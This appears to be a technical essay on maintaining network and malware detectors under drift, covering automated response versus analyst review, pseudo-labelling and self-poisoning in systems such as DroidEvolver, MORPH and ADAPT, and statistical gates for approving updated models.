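The best argument for automatic action is that some attacks move faster than analysts can review alerts. Microsoft describes an early 2024 ransomware attack on about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers at a multinational company. Automatic disruption began within two minutes and, by Microsoft's account, saved more than 2,000 devices from encryption. In a more recent case, Microsoft isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first serious alert. Microsoft chose to publish these successes, but few teams could have an analyst investigate and respond that quickly, especially at night. In the worked example, a fast attack means a high delay cost. When that cost is 45,000, review is worthwhile only between 1% and 4%.

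Automation can also examine alerts that nobody would otherwise look at. The Hacker News' *Thinking Fast and Slow in the SOC* (2026), an opinion piece favouring automation, cites an estimate that a company with 450,000 alerts a year can expect 54 real threats among those rated low in severity. At the worked costs, missing them would cost 2.7 million, but having people review all 450,000 alerts would cost over 22 million. An agent at AIDA's price could examine them for about $50,000. It would be worth running even if it missed half the threats, provided it didn't escalate too many harmless alerts.

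The case for human review is that the probabilities behind automatic action are often wrong and drift over time, and a wrong action can do serious damage. In the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 practitioners, covered in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical* (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI that detects or responds to threats, including confident but wrong output. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, recommends that teams review automated decisions especially carefully in the first 90 to 180 days. He also wants a person to be able to interrupt any action that could disrupt essential systems.

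Where an action is easy to undo, a team can have both speed and review by acting first and reviewing straight afterwards. Suppose the detector isolates a workstation for half an hour while an analyst investigates. At 500 an hour, a wrong isolation costs 250, plus 50 for the review, and a real attack doesn't spread in the meantime. Acting first and then reviewing is cheaper than waiting for the analyst when the probability of an attack is above about 5%, and cheaper than isolating without review when it is below about 97%. Most events that would otherwise require a choice between speed and review fall within that range.

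Temporary isolation needs an analyst who is free within half an hour, so a team can't rely on it at night if nobody is on duty. The analysts must also be willing to release machines that the detector isolated by mistake. Bono's trial is somewhat encouraging because a "malicious" verdict had little influence on the analysts, but about half of them misjudged the false alarms with or without it. If analysts wrongly upheld half of the mistaken isolations, at the full cost of 2,000 each, temporary isolation would still cost less than isolation without review up to an attack probability of about 94%.

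## Updating a detector without learning its own mistakes

In pseudo-labelling, a model's own predictions serve as labels for its next update. The danger is that the next model learns from wrong labels, and no user complains about them as they would if the detector wrongly isolated their machine.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a new variant of an attack appears after the current model was trained. A typical monthly update then has four steps:

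1. The current model gives every new event an attack probability.
2. Events that it classifies with at least 95% confidence receive the predicted class as their label. The rest stay unlabelled.
3. The newly labelled events join the training data.
4. A new model trains on the old and new data, and will label the next month's events.

Of 100 events from the new variant, the model labels 60 as benign and 10 as attacks with high confidence, and leaves 30 unlabelled. The update therefore adds 70 labels for this variant, and 60 of them (86%) are wrong. Overall label accuracy would not reveal this, because it would still be above 99.9% if every other label from that day's 100,000 events were correct.

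The third step also discards the model's uncertainty. An event that the model classified as benign with 95% confidence enters the training data as simply benign, as though an analyst had checked it. When attacks are as rare as in the running example, 95% is a low threshold for labelling an event benign.

The new model has trained on six "benign" examples of the variant for every correctly labelled one. Suppose it confidently labels 75 of the variant's next 100 events as benign and only five as attacks. The share of wrong labels rises to 94% and the model becomes more confident in the wrong verdict, a process called self-poisoning. If the first model had instead confidently labelled 60 events as attacks and 10 as benign, only 14% of the new labels would have been wrong, and the next model would probably have recognised more of the variant. The loop tends to reinforce whichever verdict is more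 common among the confident predictions, so it helps only if the model already gets most of those right.

### Why gradual change is easier to follow

In 2020, Kumar, Ma and Liang proved limits on the errors of self-training, assuming the data shift gradually. Alam and colleagues based the theory behind ADAPT, their malware detector, on that work.

Suppose a detector uses one feature, the number of connections a machine opens per minute. Benign machines open at most 4 and attacking machines open 8 to 12, so the model sets its threshold halfway between the two ranges, at 6. Attackers then slow down by one connection per minute each month. In the first month their range is 7 to 11, the model labels every event correctly, and the threshold moves to 5.5. After two more updates the attackers' range is 5 to 9, the threshold is 4.5, and the model has still made no labeling errors.

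If the attackers had suddenly slowed to between five and nine, the old threshold of six would have labelled the slowest attacks benign. Retraining on those labels would leave the threshold at six, because events just below it would be labelled benign and those just above it attacks. The detector would keep missing the slowest attacks, and checking it against its own labels would reveal no errors. A stricter confidence requirement would leave events near six unlabelled but would not supply the correct labels.

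If a team updated only once a quarter, the gradual change would cause the same problem, because three small steps would reach the model as one large one. Some changes are abrupt no matter how often the team updates. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *MORPH* that the model has to label at least some samples of a new malware family correctly before it can learn the rest. If it labels none of them correctly, only human labels will help.

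### DroidEvolver

DroidEvolver, the 2019 Android detector known for self-poisoning, was designed to remove the cost of labelling after the initial training. It combines five simple linear models, each of which can learn from one app at a time, and bases its verdict on a weighted sum of their scores. If a model's results move out of line with the others, DroidEvolver classes it as "ageing", leaves it out of the vote and retrains it, using the group's verdict as the correct label.

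DroidEvolver's correction method works if one model has gone out of date and the other four are right. But if four models miss a new malware family and the fifth detects it, DroidEvolver changes the fifth to match them. The models all learned from the same original data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined DroidEvolver in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021) and exposed its self-poisoning. When they removed biases from the original experiments, including an unrealistic ratio of benign apps to malware, DroidEvolver's performance declined rapidly. They traced the decline to flaws in both how it produced pseudo-labels and how it learned from them.

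The ratio of malware to benign apps matters partly because it affects what share of the detector's "malware" labels are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of malware and 2% of benign apps. Among 1,000 apps, half of them malware, it produces 400 correct "malware" labels and 10 wrong ones. If 10% are malware, it produces 80 correct labels and 18 wrong ones. At a network's base rate of 0.1%, it would produce about one correct label and 20 wrong ones.

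Kan and colleagues proposed a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, and concluded that pseudo-labels remain promising if designers take great care to avoid such feedback loops. The new version also did poorly in later tests. On Android apps from 2019 to 2021, Alam and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.233 for DroidEvolver++. They were testing it as a rival to their own system, but it failed at its main purpose, because its updates made it slightly worse than the same models without any updates.

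### Choosing pseudo-labels more carefully

MORPH replaces the linear models with a neural network and selects malware and benign samples by different rules. Each month it randomly selects samples from those predicted to be malware with a probability above 0.6, then adds an equal number of its most confident benign predictions. The reasoning is that malware changes to avoid detection, so a low-confidence malware prediction is often right and adds new information, while a low-confidence benign prediction may be missed malware. MORPH also keeps its original, verified training data, which makes up half of every training batch.

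MORPH raised average F1 by about 4% on the Android apps and by less than 1% on EMBER, a collection of Windows files, compared with the same network without updates. The gain was larger when the original model had more limited training data. When Alam and colleagues restricted the Windows training data to five malware families, F1 rose by 36.6%, though false positives also increased in later months. On the Android apps, slight self-poisoning appeared towards the end of the test.

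ADAPT, a later system from two of the same researchers, adjusts its two thresholds every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence this month + (1 − λ) × old threshold

It calculates the model's average confidence separately for events predicted as malware and as benign, and λ sets how quickly the thresholds move. If the malware threshold is 0.70, average confidence in malware predictions has dropped to 0.60, and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.65. The lower threshold lets changed malware continue to enter the training data, but it also relaxes the requirement just when the model has become less certain. On APIGraph, the best starting thresholds were between 0.63 and 0.70 for malware and between 0.96 and 0.98 for benign apps. The "benign" labels were much more accurate than the "malware" labels, which became less accurate after about four years.

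ADAPT also uses mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of examples. A blend that is 70% malware and 30% benign gets the label 0.7, so the model learns to give intermediate probabilities to intermediate cases. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, which can let wrong predictions past the thresholds. On APIGraph, mixup brought the confidence of XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, closer to its accuracy. But XGBoost's detection barely improved, since removing mixup lowered its F1 over the first six months by only 0.002. For a neural network, removing mixup lowered F1 from 0.852 to 0.815.

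Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT and several other methods on five datasets. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the test periods. The methods in the second, fifth and sixth columns all use XGBoost.

| Test data | Never updated | DroidEvolver++ | INSOMNIA, adapted to malware | ADAPT | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 0.449 | 0.347 | 0.498 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
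| Android apps, 2013–2018 (APIGraph) | 0.665 | 0.423 | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows files, 2020 (BODMAS) | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows files, 2018 (EMBER) | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.608 | 0.882 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

ADAPT recovered about half of what correct labels would have recovered on the first Android collection, and about a third on the second. Detection decayed little on the other three, and there DroidEvolver++ and INSOMNIA did worse than a model that was never updated. A team should therefore run the month-by-month test described earlier before it turns on self-training, because self-training can do little to improve a detector that barely decays and may make it worse.

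On APIGraph, ADAPT reduced the share of malware that XGBoost missed from 43% to 22%, but raised its false-positive rate from 1.0% to 2.3%. On the running example's network, the same increase would add nearly 1,300 false alarms a day. The low threshold for malware is also much riskier there, because half of the alarms are already false. MORPH and ADAPT can rely on low-confidence malware predictions only because malware makes up a fair share of their data.

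### Learning from unlabelled files

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) tries to stop each model from inheriting its predecessor's errors. At every update, it trains a fresh labelling model on the old labelled Windows files and the new unlabelled ones. The model learns to represent both sets in the same way, so that what it learns from the old files applies to the new ones. LFreeDA then keeps a pseudo-label only if its confidence is at least 0.95 and the file is not among the 20% that fit their predicted class worst. The second condition is meant to catch confident mistakes, which may not resemble genuine members of the class.

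On malware from July to November 2024, this selection kept 61% of the files and raised the share of correct labels from 79.8% to 88.2%. A final classifier trained on the selected files averaged 82% accuracy on the following months, 8 to 13 percentage points better than models that were never updated and at most four points below models retrained with correct labels. It also roughly matched the method in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* when that method had 300 correct labels for new files. Still, about a third of the test files were malware, so calling every file benign would have scored about 67%.

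LFreeDA was much weaker with small classes. In a test with seven malware families and a benign class, the final accuracy was 53%, and the labelling model did clearly better on classes with at least 244 new samples. LFreeDA also assumes that the new data contain the same classes as the old. The benign files had no dates, so Li and Bertino had to assume that benign software stayed stable, which would be hard to defend for network traffic.

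### Self-training on network traffic

INSOMNIA is a network intrusion detector that combines estimated labels with active learning. Andresini and colleagues used explanation methods to see how the model responded to drift. They also extended the *TESSERACT* tests to network data and found that a detector has to account for drift to be effective. The INSOMNIA scores in the table come from a version that Alam and colleagues adapted to malware, so they don't measure how well the original works on network data. On APIGraph, the adapted version held up for about two years and then declined sharply, so a short trial would have missed the decline.

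NetSight, the detector tested on the Kyoto traffic, needs no new human labels. It learns what an average normal event looks like and scores each new event by its similarity to that average. It then compares the score with the distributions of scores for normal events and for attacks, both estimated from the training data, and gives the event the label that makes its score more likely. It calculates scores at two points in its neural network and uses those from the point that better separates normal events from attacks. Unlike MORPH and ADAPT, it labels every event, even when the label is doubtful.

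When a statistical test shows that normal traffic has shifted, NetSight retrains on a small selection of old and new events. To preserve what the model has already learned, it penalises changes in the similarities the model computes between those events. NetSight's F1 on Kyoto traffic from 2011 was 0.963. On the same traffic, Mousavipour and colleagues measured 0.893 for the system by Han and colleagues and 0.948 for another system, both of which had correct labels for 5% of the new data. By 2014, all three systems did no better than chance, as described in the section on decay.

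The change from CICIDS2017 to the 2019 denial-of-service data was more abrupt. NetSight scored 0.418 before its update and improved by only 1.4% afterwards. About 30% of the test events were attacks, so flagging every event would have scored about 0.46. The exact scores mean little because most of the benign test events were synthetic, but the theory predicts this failure when the data switches all at once to a different network.

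### What a few human labels buy

To see what active learning adds, Alam and colleagues compared three ways of updating XGBoost with 50 correct labels a month:

| Labels added each month | F1, Android apps, 2020–2021 | F1, APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen at random | 0.625 | 0.792 |
| 50 with the least confident predictions | 0.813 | 0.887 |
| 50 with the least confident predictions, plus ADAPT's pseudo-labels | 0.817 | 0.894 |

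Choosing the labels well made a large difference, and adding pseudo-labels made a small one. On APIGraph, the pseudo-labels reduced missed malware from 16% to 10% but more than doubled the false-positive rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%. These scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, where retraining on all the correct labels scored only 0.683 and 0.855. A model is very unlikely to learn more from 50 labels a month than from all of them, so the two experiments must have differed in other ways.

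The first collection has only about 1,160 apps a month, about 46 of them malicious, so 50 well-chosen labels could cover much of the difficult malware. The running example has three million events and 3,000 attacks a month, and one analyst checking 80 events a day would label about 1,700 events a month.

Pseudo-labels may be more useful for reducing the number of human labels needed. When MORPH replaced the 100 human labels with pseudo-labels every second month, performance was comparable to using human labels every month. The human labels in the remaining months also limited self-poisoning.

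Active learning looks less effective in long tests. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, report that HCC, the system with two confidence functions from the AURORA comparison, reached an F1 of 0.924 on seven years of APIGraph data but only 0.43 on LAMDA, a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Their own system, CITADEL, scored 0.777 on LAMDA. LAMDA's uneven mix of malware and benign apps may explain part of the difference between datasets. About half of its apps from 2013 are malware, but only 23 of some 44,700 from 2025 are, so the latest scores depend on a handful of apps.

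### What uncertainty sampling misses

In the worked example, uncertainty sampling would send analysts the 30 events that the model left unlabelled. The analysts would correctly label all 30 as attacks, but the 60 attacks that the model confidently mislabelled would still enter the training data as benign, so 60% of the variant's labels would be wrong.

Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder likewise criticise the common practice of choosing Android apps near the boundary between the classes, which they say has no theoretical grounding as a way to adapt to new data. CITADEL tries to fix this by adding distance from known examples:

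selection score = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

The margin is the difference between the two highest class probabilities, and the distance is how far the event lies from its nearest labelled neighbour. CITADEL rescales confidence, margin and distance to run from 0 to 1. With only two classes, the margin is twice the confidence minus one, so after rescaling it equals the confidence, and the score counts uncertainty twice but unfamiliarity only once. The most unfamiliar event in the month scores only 1 if the model is fully confident about it, while the least confident event scores at least 2. Analysts with a small labelling budget could still use it up before they reach the confident mistakes. A team can avoid this by reserving part of the budget for unfamiliar events, whatever the model's confidence.

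Labeling only the events a model is least certain about gives a biased estimate of its error rate. Suppose the model makes 30 errors on its 100 least certain events and nine on the other 900. Its true error rate is 3.9%, but analysts who label only the uncertain events will measure 30%. If they measure 20% on the same kind of sample next month, they still won't know whether errors among confident predictions have gone up or down.

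Weighting can't correct such a sample, because the other 900 events had no chance of selection. The random audit sample therefore needs a separate budget. If the team later trains on it, they need a new sample for the next test.

### When the baseline follows the attacker

Detectors that relearn normal behaviour adapt to gradual change, so they can also learn to accept an attack that grows gradually. Suppose a detector raises an alert when a server sends out 50% more data than last month's average, and updates that average every month. If the volume grows by 40% a month, the detector never raises an alert, even though the server is sending 7.5 times as much after six months. The cause may be a successful new product or somebody copying the company's files, and volume alone doesn't distinguish the two.

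A second, older baseline makes such growth visible. Compared with the original average, the volume crosses the 50% limit in the second month. The team then has to decide whether the growth is legitimate before accepting the new level as normal.

*ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) limits what a network detector may learn as normal. The detector receives a small set of verified benign traffic and a large unlabelled stream. It groups the stream into clusters and labels a cluster normal if at least one verified benign event falls in it, and anomalous otherwise. It uses these labels to learn how to represent traffic, but builds its final model of normality only from the verified events.

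Across five network datasets, ACORN-IDS improved F1 by an average of 62% over the best competing method that also adapts without labels. But Fuhrman and colleagues created the drift by sorting benign traffic into groups and introducing them one after another, so the tests don't show how it performs as a real network changes. The clustering rule can also mislabel attacks that resemble benign traffic, because a single benign event is enough for it to treat a whole cluster as normal. The separate model of normality limits the damage only as long as the verified set is clean. That set also needs regular additions, because a fixed set would eventually make legitimate new traffic look suspicious.

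Deliberate poisoning makes it harder to update a detector safely. Alam and colleagues warn that crafted samples could cause pseudo-labelling to reinforce wrong predictions, leading to lasting false negatives or false positives. They consider defence against targeted poisoning an open problem, although some of these methods cope fairly well with random label errors. A good score under ordinary drift therefore doesn't show that a detector is safe against an adversary who knows it is learning.

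### What an operator can do

The first safeguard is a protected set of verified labels that no pseudo-label can overwrite. Every round of training should include part of this set, as in MORPH, to help the model keep detecting attacks that have become rare. The team should keep the rest out of training and use it to check each update. Both parts need fresh, human-verified events, since a protected set from last year contains no examples of this year's new attacks.

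Caps on pseudo-labels limit how far one update can move the model. The cap should apply to each class, because otherwise nearly 100,000 "benign" labels a day will far outnumber the rest. MORPH's rule of using equal numbers from each class is one such cap, though it teaches the model a base rate of 50%, which the team has to correct with the odds formula. Capping each cluster of similar events also helps. With a limit of ten "benign" labels per cluster, the new variant would add at most ten wrong labels instead of 60, provided its events fell into one cluster. A cap gives people more time to notice the error, though it doesn't make the labels more accurate.

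Delay works in a similar way. If the team waits 30 days before the detector learns from an event, some verdicts from analysts and antivirus vendors will arrive in time to replace wrong pseudo-labels. But the deployed model will be a month further behind, and larger steps are harder to follow, as the example with the slowing attackers shows. It makes sense to wait longer before learning from "benign" labels on unfamiliar events than from routine traffic, where there is less to find out.

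Analysts can catch the confident mistakes by labeling events from unfamiliar clusters. If the 100 events of the new variant form a cluster unlike anything in the verified data, an analyst can check ten of them at random. All ten are attacks, so the team can withhold the 60 "benign" labels from the next model's training data. At 80 checks a day, one analyst could examine eight clusters. The method is less reliable when a cluster contains a few attacks among many benign events. If 5% of the events are attacks, ten random checks will miss all of them about 60% of the time, so finding no attacks justifies accepting the cluster's labels only up to the cap.

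## Deciding whether an updated model should replace the old one

However carefully a team chooses its training labels, someone still has to decide whether the updated model (the challenger) should replace the one in service (the incumbent). Many systems skip this decision. When a statistical monitor signals drift, they retrain the detector and put the new model into service.

### What a drift alarm establishes

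A drift alarm shows only that traffic has changed. A new video-call system may trigger one even if the current model classifies every call correctly, and retraining would then bring little benefit.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested how well alarms predict the value of an update. At 250 alarms in simulated traffic, they measured the difference in performance between the challenger and the incumbent over the next five windows. The strength of the drift signal had almost no relation to that difference, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. The incumbent's accuracy just before the alarm was a much better predictor, with lower accuracy associated with a larger benefit from updating (correlations between −0.67 and −0.70). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that is right 60% of the time has more room for improvement than one that is right 95% of the time.

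*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses a similar check, allowing retraining only after drift is confirmed, labels have arrived and the incumbent has lost a set amount of accuracy. But a drop in the incumbent's accuracy does not guarantee that the challenger will do better. If attackers have found traffic that the detector's features cannot distinguish from normal use, both models will miss it. The procedure therefore also tests the challenger on live traffic.

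### Why some updates looked harmful

In their first experiments, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that replacing the old model after every confirmed alarm could be worse than never updating it. They used three public network traffic datasets, CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Each simulated stream had 100 windows of 128 flows, half of them attacks, and in most experiments the stream shifted gradually from one mix of traffic to another. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally.

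The harm came largely from two disadvantages that the experiment gave the challengers. One was that they had to use preprocessing fitted to the incumbent's training data, although they had trained on newer traffic. This preprocessing rescaled each flow's features and condensed them into eight numbers before classification. With it, always deploying the challenger on ToN-IoT scored 4.95 points below never updating. When each challenger fitted its own preprocessing, the same policy scored 1.03 points above never updating on the same streams.

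Much of the original loss came from a few streams. Seven of the thirty lost more than ten points, while the median stream lost 2.4. The classifier, a support vector machine, was also unusually fragile. More robust methods, including random forests and a neural network, showed no net loss under the same drift.

The challengers' other disadvantage was having less training data. The incumbent had learned from 2,000 flows per class and each challenger from only 512. To isolate this effect, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues gave challengers their own preprocessing, ran streams with no drift and proposed updates at random. They also tried two approval gates that compared the models on 32 labelled flows, one accepting ties and the other rejecting them. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never updating.

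| Policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 per class, always deploy | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| 512 per class, gate accepts ties | −0.73 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| 512 per class, gate rejects ties | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 per class, always deploy | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

When the old and updated models had equal amounts of data, the average harm disappeared. This was expected, because without drift two such models are almost identical.

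The more informative test was under drift, where raising the challenger's data from 512 to 2,000 samples per class at first seemed to add 0.82, 1.66 and 1.00 points. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then found that between 11% and 36% of the flows were exact duplicates of others, with copies in both the training and test data. When they kept all copies of a flow in the same set, the gains were 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points. All three were statistically significant, but the last was below the half point they had set in advance as the smallest gain that would matter.

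Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, the false-positive rate fell from 31.2% to 27.5%, while recall fell from 97.9% to 97.5%. A false-positive rate near 30% is about 300 times that of the running example, so the study is evidence about how to compare models, but it doesn't show that the detector is ready to deploy.

### Nine update policies

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also compared nine update policies under drift, using challengers with 2,000 samples per class and their own preprocessing. Two of the policies, ATC and DoC, estimate each model's accuracy from its confidence, without labels for the new traffic. DDM and ADWIN trigger retraining when they detect a rise in errors on a few labelled events. The table gives the gain over never updating, in points of balanced accuracy.

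| Policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | 9.44 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| Gate with 32 labels, accepts ties | 9.53 | 4.05 | 2.70 |
| Gate with 32 labels, rejects ties | 9.28 | 3.83 | 2.28 |
| ATC | 8.80 | 3.84 | 2.60 |
| DoC | 6.85 | 3.47 | 2.71 |
| Ensemble with calibrated probabilities | 9.35 | 3.64 | 2.26 |
| Retrain on half old, half new data | 8.55 | 1.99 | 1.28 |
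| Retrain when DDM signals | 8.66 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A different policy did best on each dataset, and several of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. ADWIN did badly mainly because it was left at its default settings, which rarely triggered an update. These results were obtained before identical flows were separated. Repeating the tests with that correction made some of the comparisons less certain, but again no policy was best on every dataset.

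The ranking also depended on how much training data the challengers had. Without drift, DoC beat always deploying by 1.93 points on CICIDS2017 when challengers had 512 samples per class. With 2,000 samples per class, its lead was about 0.4 points and no longer statistically clear. A team that compares update policies using poorly trained challengers may choose a safeguard against a problem that more training data would have removed.

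### Thirteen replays in time order

Because the simulations mixed traffic artificially, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also ran thirteen replays of real traffic in the order it was recorded. In these replays, deploying every updated model never did worse than never updating. Four of the replays show how much the value of a gate varied. The second column gives the balanced accuracy of a model that was never updated, and the columns after it give the gain over that model.

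| Replay | Never updated | Always deploy | Gate accepts ties | Gate rejects ties | Formal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +27.6 | +28.8 | +0.9 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.5 | +6.0 | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on 20% | 82.9% | +8.4 | +9.9 | +11.1 | +10.8 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on 40% | 84.2% | +7.6 | +8.4 | +9.0 | +6.9 |

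The formal gate approves an updated model only when statistical evidence shows that it is better than the old one, and it limits the risk of a false approval over the detector's whole service life. In the first replay, the old model was tested on attacks it had not been trained on and did little better than chance. Almost any update would have been an improvement, but the gate rejected or delayed nearly all of them.

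Thirteen replays without net harm don't show that harm is rare in practice. CICIDS2017 covers only five days, and ToN-IoT, where the simulated losses were worst, could not be replayed because it has no timestamps.

### When an approval gate is worth having

The evidence against a universal gate is fairly strong. When updated models had their own preprocessing and as much data as the old model, simple gates had no clear benefit on average, and they delayed replacement when the old model's performance had collapsed.

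But many teams can't give every challenger that much data. Going from 512 to 2,000 samples per class takes 2,976 more labels per update, or 37 working days for an analyst who checks 80 events a day. The same analyst can label 32 events for a gate in less than half a day. When the challenger has learned from less data than the incumbent, a gate is a safeguard that takes little labeling. It also guards against the occasional disastrous update, which an average over many updates can hide.

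A gate with 32 labels is crude, however, because with 16 attacks and 16 benign flows, classifying one flow differently changes balanced accuracy by about three points. In the original experiments, 23% of the updates approved by the gate that accepted ties later did worse than the incumbent would have. At the running example's base rate, 97% of random samples of 32 events would contain no attack, so the test needs confirmed and seeded attacks.

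The strictness of the gate should therefore depend on how well the incumbent is performing. If labelled events show that the incumbent is failing badly, the team should accept weaker evidence and release the challenger quickly, in stages. If the incumbent is performing well, waiting does little harm, and the team should require stronger evidence before replacing it. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues suggest a similar rule but did not test it. They also assumed that nobody was manipulating the training data or the labels, so their gates are not a defence against poisoning.

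### A test set that training never touches

The approval test uses verified events that the team has kept out of training. The team should also remove exact duplicates of flows between the training and test sets, since a model can score well on them by memorizing them. It should score recent and older attacks separately, because a challenger trained mostly on this month's traffic may do well on this month's attacks but fail on last year's, which attackers can still use.

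Even a protected test set wears out. Developers who learn that a model failed will change it and try again, and after enough attempts a model may pass because it suits that particular set. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labels are enough to prevent this. If developers see the pass or fail result of H successive tests, there are 2^H possible histories, and the test has to remain reliable in all of them:

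n = (H × ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error in the measured accuracy and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For 32 tests, with δ at 0.0001, measuring accuracy to within five points takes about 6,300 labels. Measuring it to within one point takes about 157,000 labels, or nearly 2,000 working days for one analyst. Hiding the test results from the developers reduces the 157,000 to about 63,000. The system by Renggli and colleagues counts how often a test set has been used and signals that a new one is needed when the set has reached its limit. Developers can then use the old set in their own experiments.

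For a network detector, these numbers should refer to attacks, because overall accuracy barely changes when attacks are rare. A team that updates monthly and replaces its test set once a year would need about 3,500 confirmed attacks to measure recall to within five percentage points at the same level of reliability. Few teams have that many, but comparing two models directly takes far fewer labels.

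### Comparing the models event by event

Suppose the updated model and the old one classify the same 2,000 test events and disagree on 60. The updated model is right on 38 of those and the old one on 22. On the other 1,940 events, both are right or both are wrong, so those events don't affect the difference in accuracy. Analysts therefore need to label only the 60 disagreements to calculate that difference, which is (38 − 22) / 2,000, or 0.8 percentage points.

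If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22, in either direction, would be 0.052. This is the exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test. The evidence for the challenger is suggestive but not strong, and a team that had set its limit at 0.05 would narrowly withhold approval. A one-sided test, which counts only splits that favor the challenger, gives 0.026. The team must choose between the one-sided and two-sided tests before it sees the result.

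Ignoring the pairing would waste much of this evidence. If the old model was right on 1,900 events and the updated model on 1,916, comparing the totals as if they came from separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.23.

The test assumes that the disagreements are independent. Suppose 15 of the challenger's 38 wins came from a single burst of port scanning. If that burst counts as one event, the score is 24 to 22, which is too close to show that either model is better.

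A statistically significant gain may also be too small to justify deploying the challenger. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate the minimum improvement by dividing the cost of deployment by the average cost of an error. If deployment costs 3,000 and an average error costs 10, the challenger has to prevent at least 300 errors before the next update. The cost of training the challenger should not count, because that money has already been spent.

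### An overall gain that hides a loss

The same 60 disagreements look very different when the team sorts them by type of event:

| True type of event | Challenger right | Incumbent right |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 24 | 4 |
| Password guessing | 12 | 4 |
| Data theft | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 38 | 22 |

If the incumbent catches 34 of the 40 cases of data theft in the test set and the challenger catches 22, recall for data theft falls from 85% to 55%. The p-value for this loss is 0.004, and the loss remains significant after a correction for testing three types of event. The evidence that the challenger is worse at finding data theft is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is better overall. A team that cares about data theft should reject this challenger, or keep the incumbent running beside it to detect that type of attack.

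*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, uses the term "negative flips" for cases like the 22 that the incumbent got right and the challenger got wrong. The 38 opposite cases are "positive flips". The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so a challenger can be more accurate overall and still miss many attacks that the incumbent caught.

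Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured how often an updated detector misses malware that the previous version caught. They updated Android malware detectors with three months of new apps at a time, using methods that keep little or no old data. When tested on past and current apps, a neural network typically stopped detecting about 3% of the test malware after an update, and a simpler linear model about 6%. Retraining the neural network on all old and new data cut the loss to about 1%.

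Ghiani and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on apps the old model had classified correctly. For one update method, this reduced negative flips among malware (samples the old model detected but the new one missed) from 3.40% to 1.19% on one dataset and raised F1 slightly. On another dataset, negative flips fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but overall recall also fell, from 85% to 81%, so a low rate of negative flips is not sufficient reason to approve an update. The study tested only Android detectors, but a network team can count negative flips in the same way.

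An update can also weaken a model on events that both versions still classify correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update may make a model easier to fool with small alterations to its inputs. A team can check for this by testing both models on altered versions of the same attacks.

The limits on acceptable losses have to suit the network. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tolerated a drop of one percentage point in recall and a rise of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate. In the running example, that rise would add 500 false alarms a day to the existing 100.

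### Running the challenger in silence

An updated model that passes these tests can run beside the old one on live traffic, scoring every event without acting on any, which researchers often call shadow mode. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) applies the idea to cryptocurrency forecasting. A retrained model replaces the old one only after the outcomes of its new predictions are known, and only if it did sufficiently better. In intrusion detection, analysts have to supply the true labels, which don't become available on their own as market prices do.

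Analysts can again concentrate on the events where the two models disagree. Suppose that both models flag 170 of a day's events, the old model alone flags 25 and the updated model alone flags 40. One analyst can check all 65 disagreements in a day. The results show which model catches more attacks and which raises more false alarms, but not how many attacks both models miss. Analysts also cannot test the updated model on traffic that never arrives because the old model has blocked the connection.

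The silent run also shows what will happen at the existing thresholds. Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* describes how a new model can rank fraud better and still disrupt the work of customers who act automatically on high scores, because it shifts the scores. If the incumbent gives 120 events a day an attack probability above 0.90 and the challenger does so for 300, a fixed threshold of 0.90 would more than double the number of blocks. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) therefore requires requalifying the threshold after retraining. For a detector that blocks connections, this means checking the challenger's calibration on the events it would have blocked.

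### Releasing in stages

The final test is to let the updated model act on a small part of the network before it takes over the rest. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows why this matters, although the fault was in behavioural detection rules that the company sent to customers' machines, not in the machine-learning models that its security software also uses.

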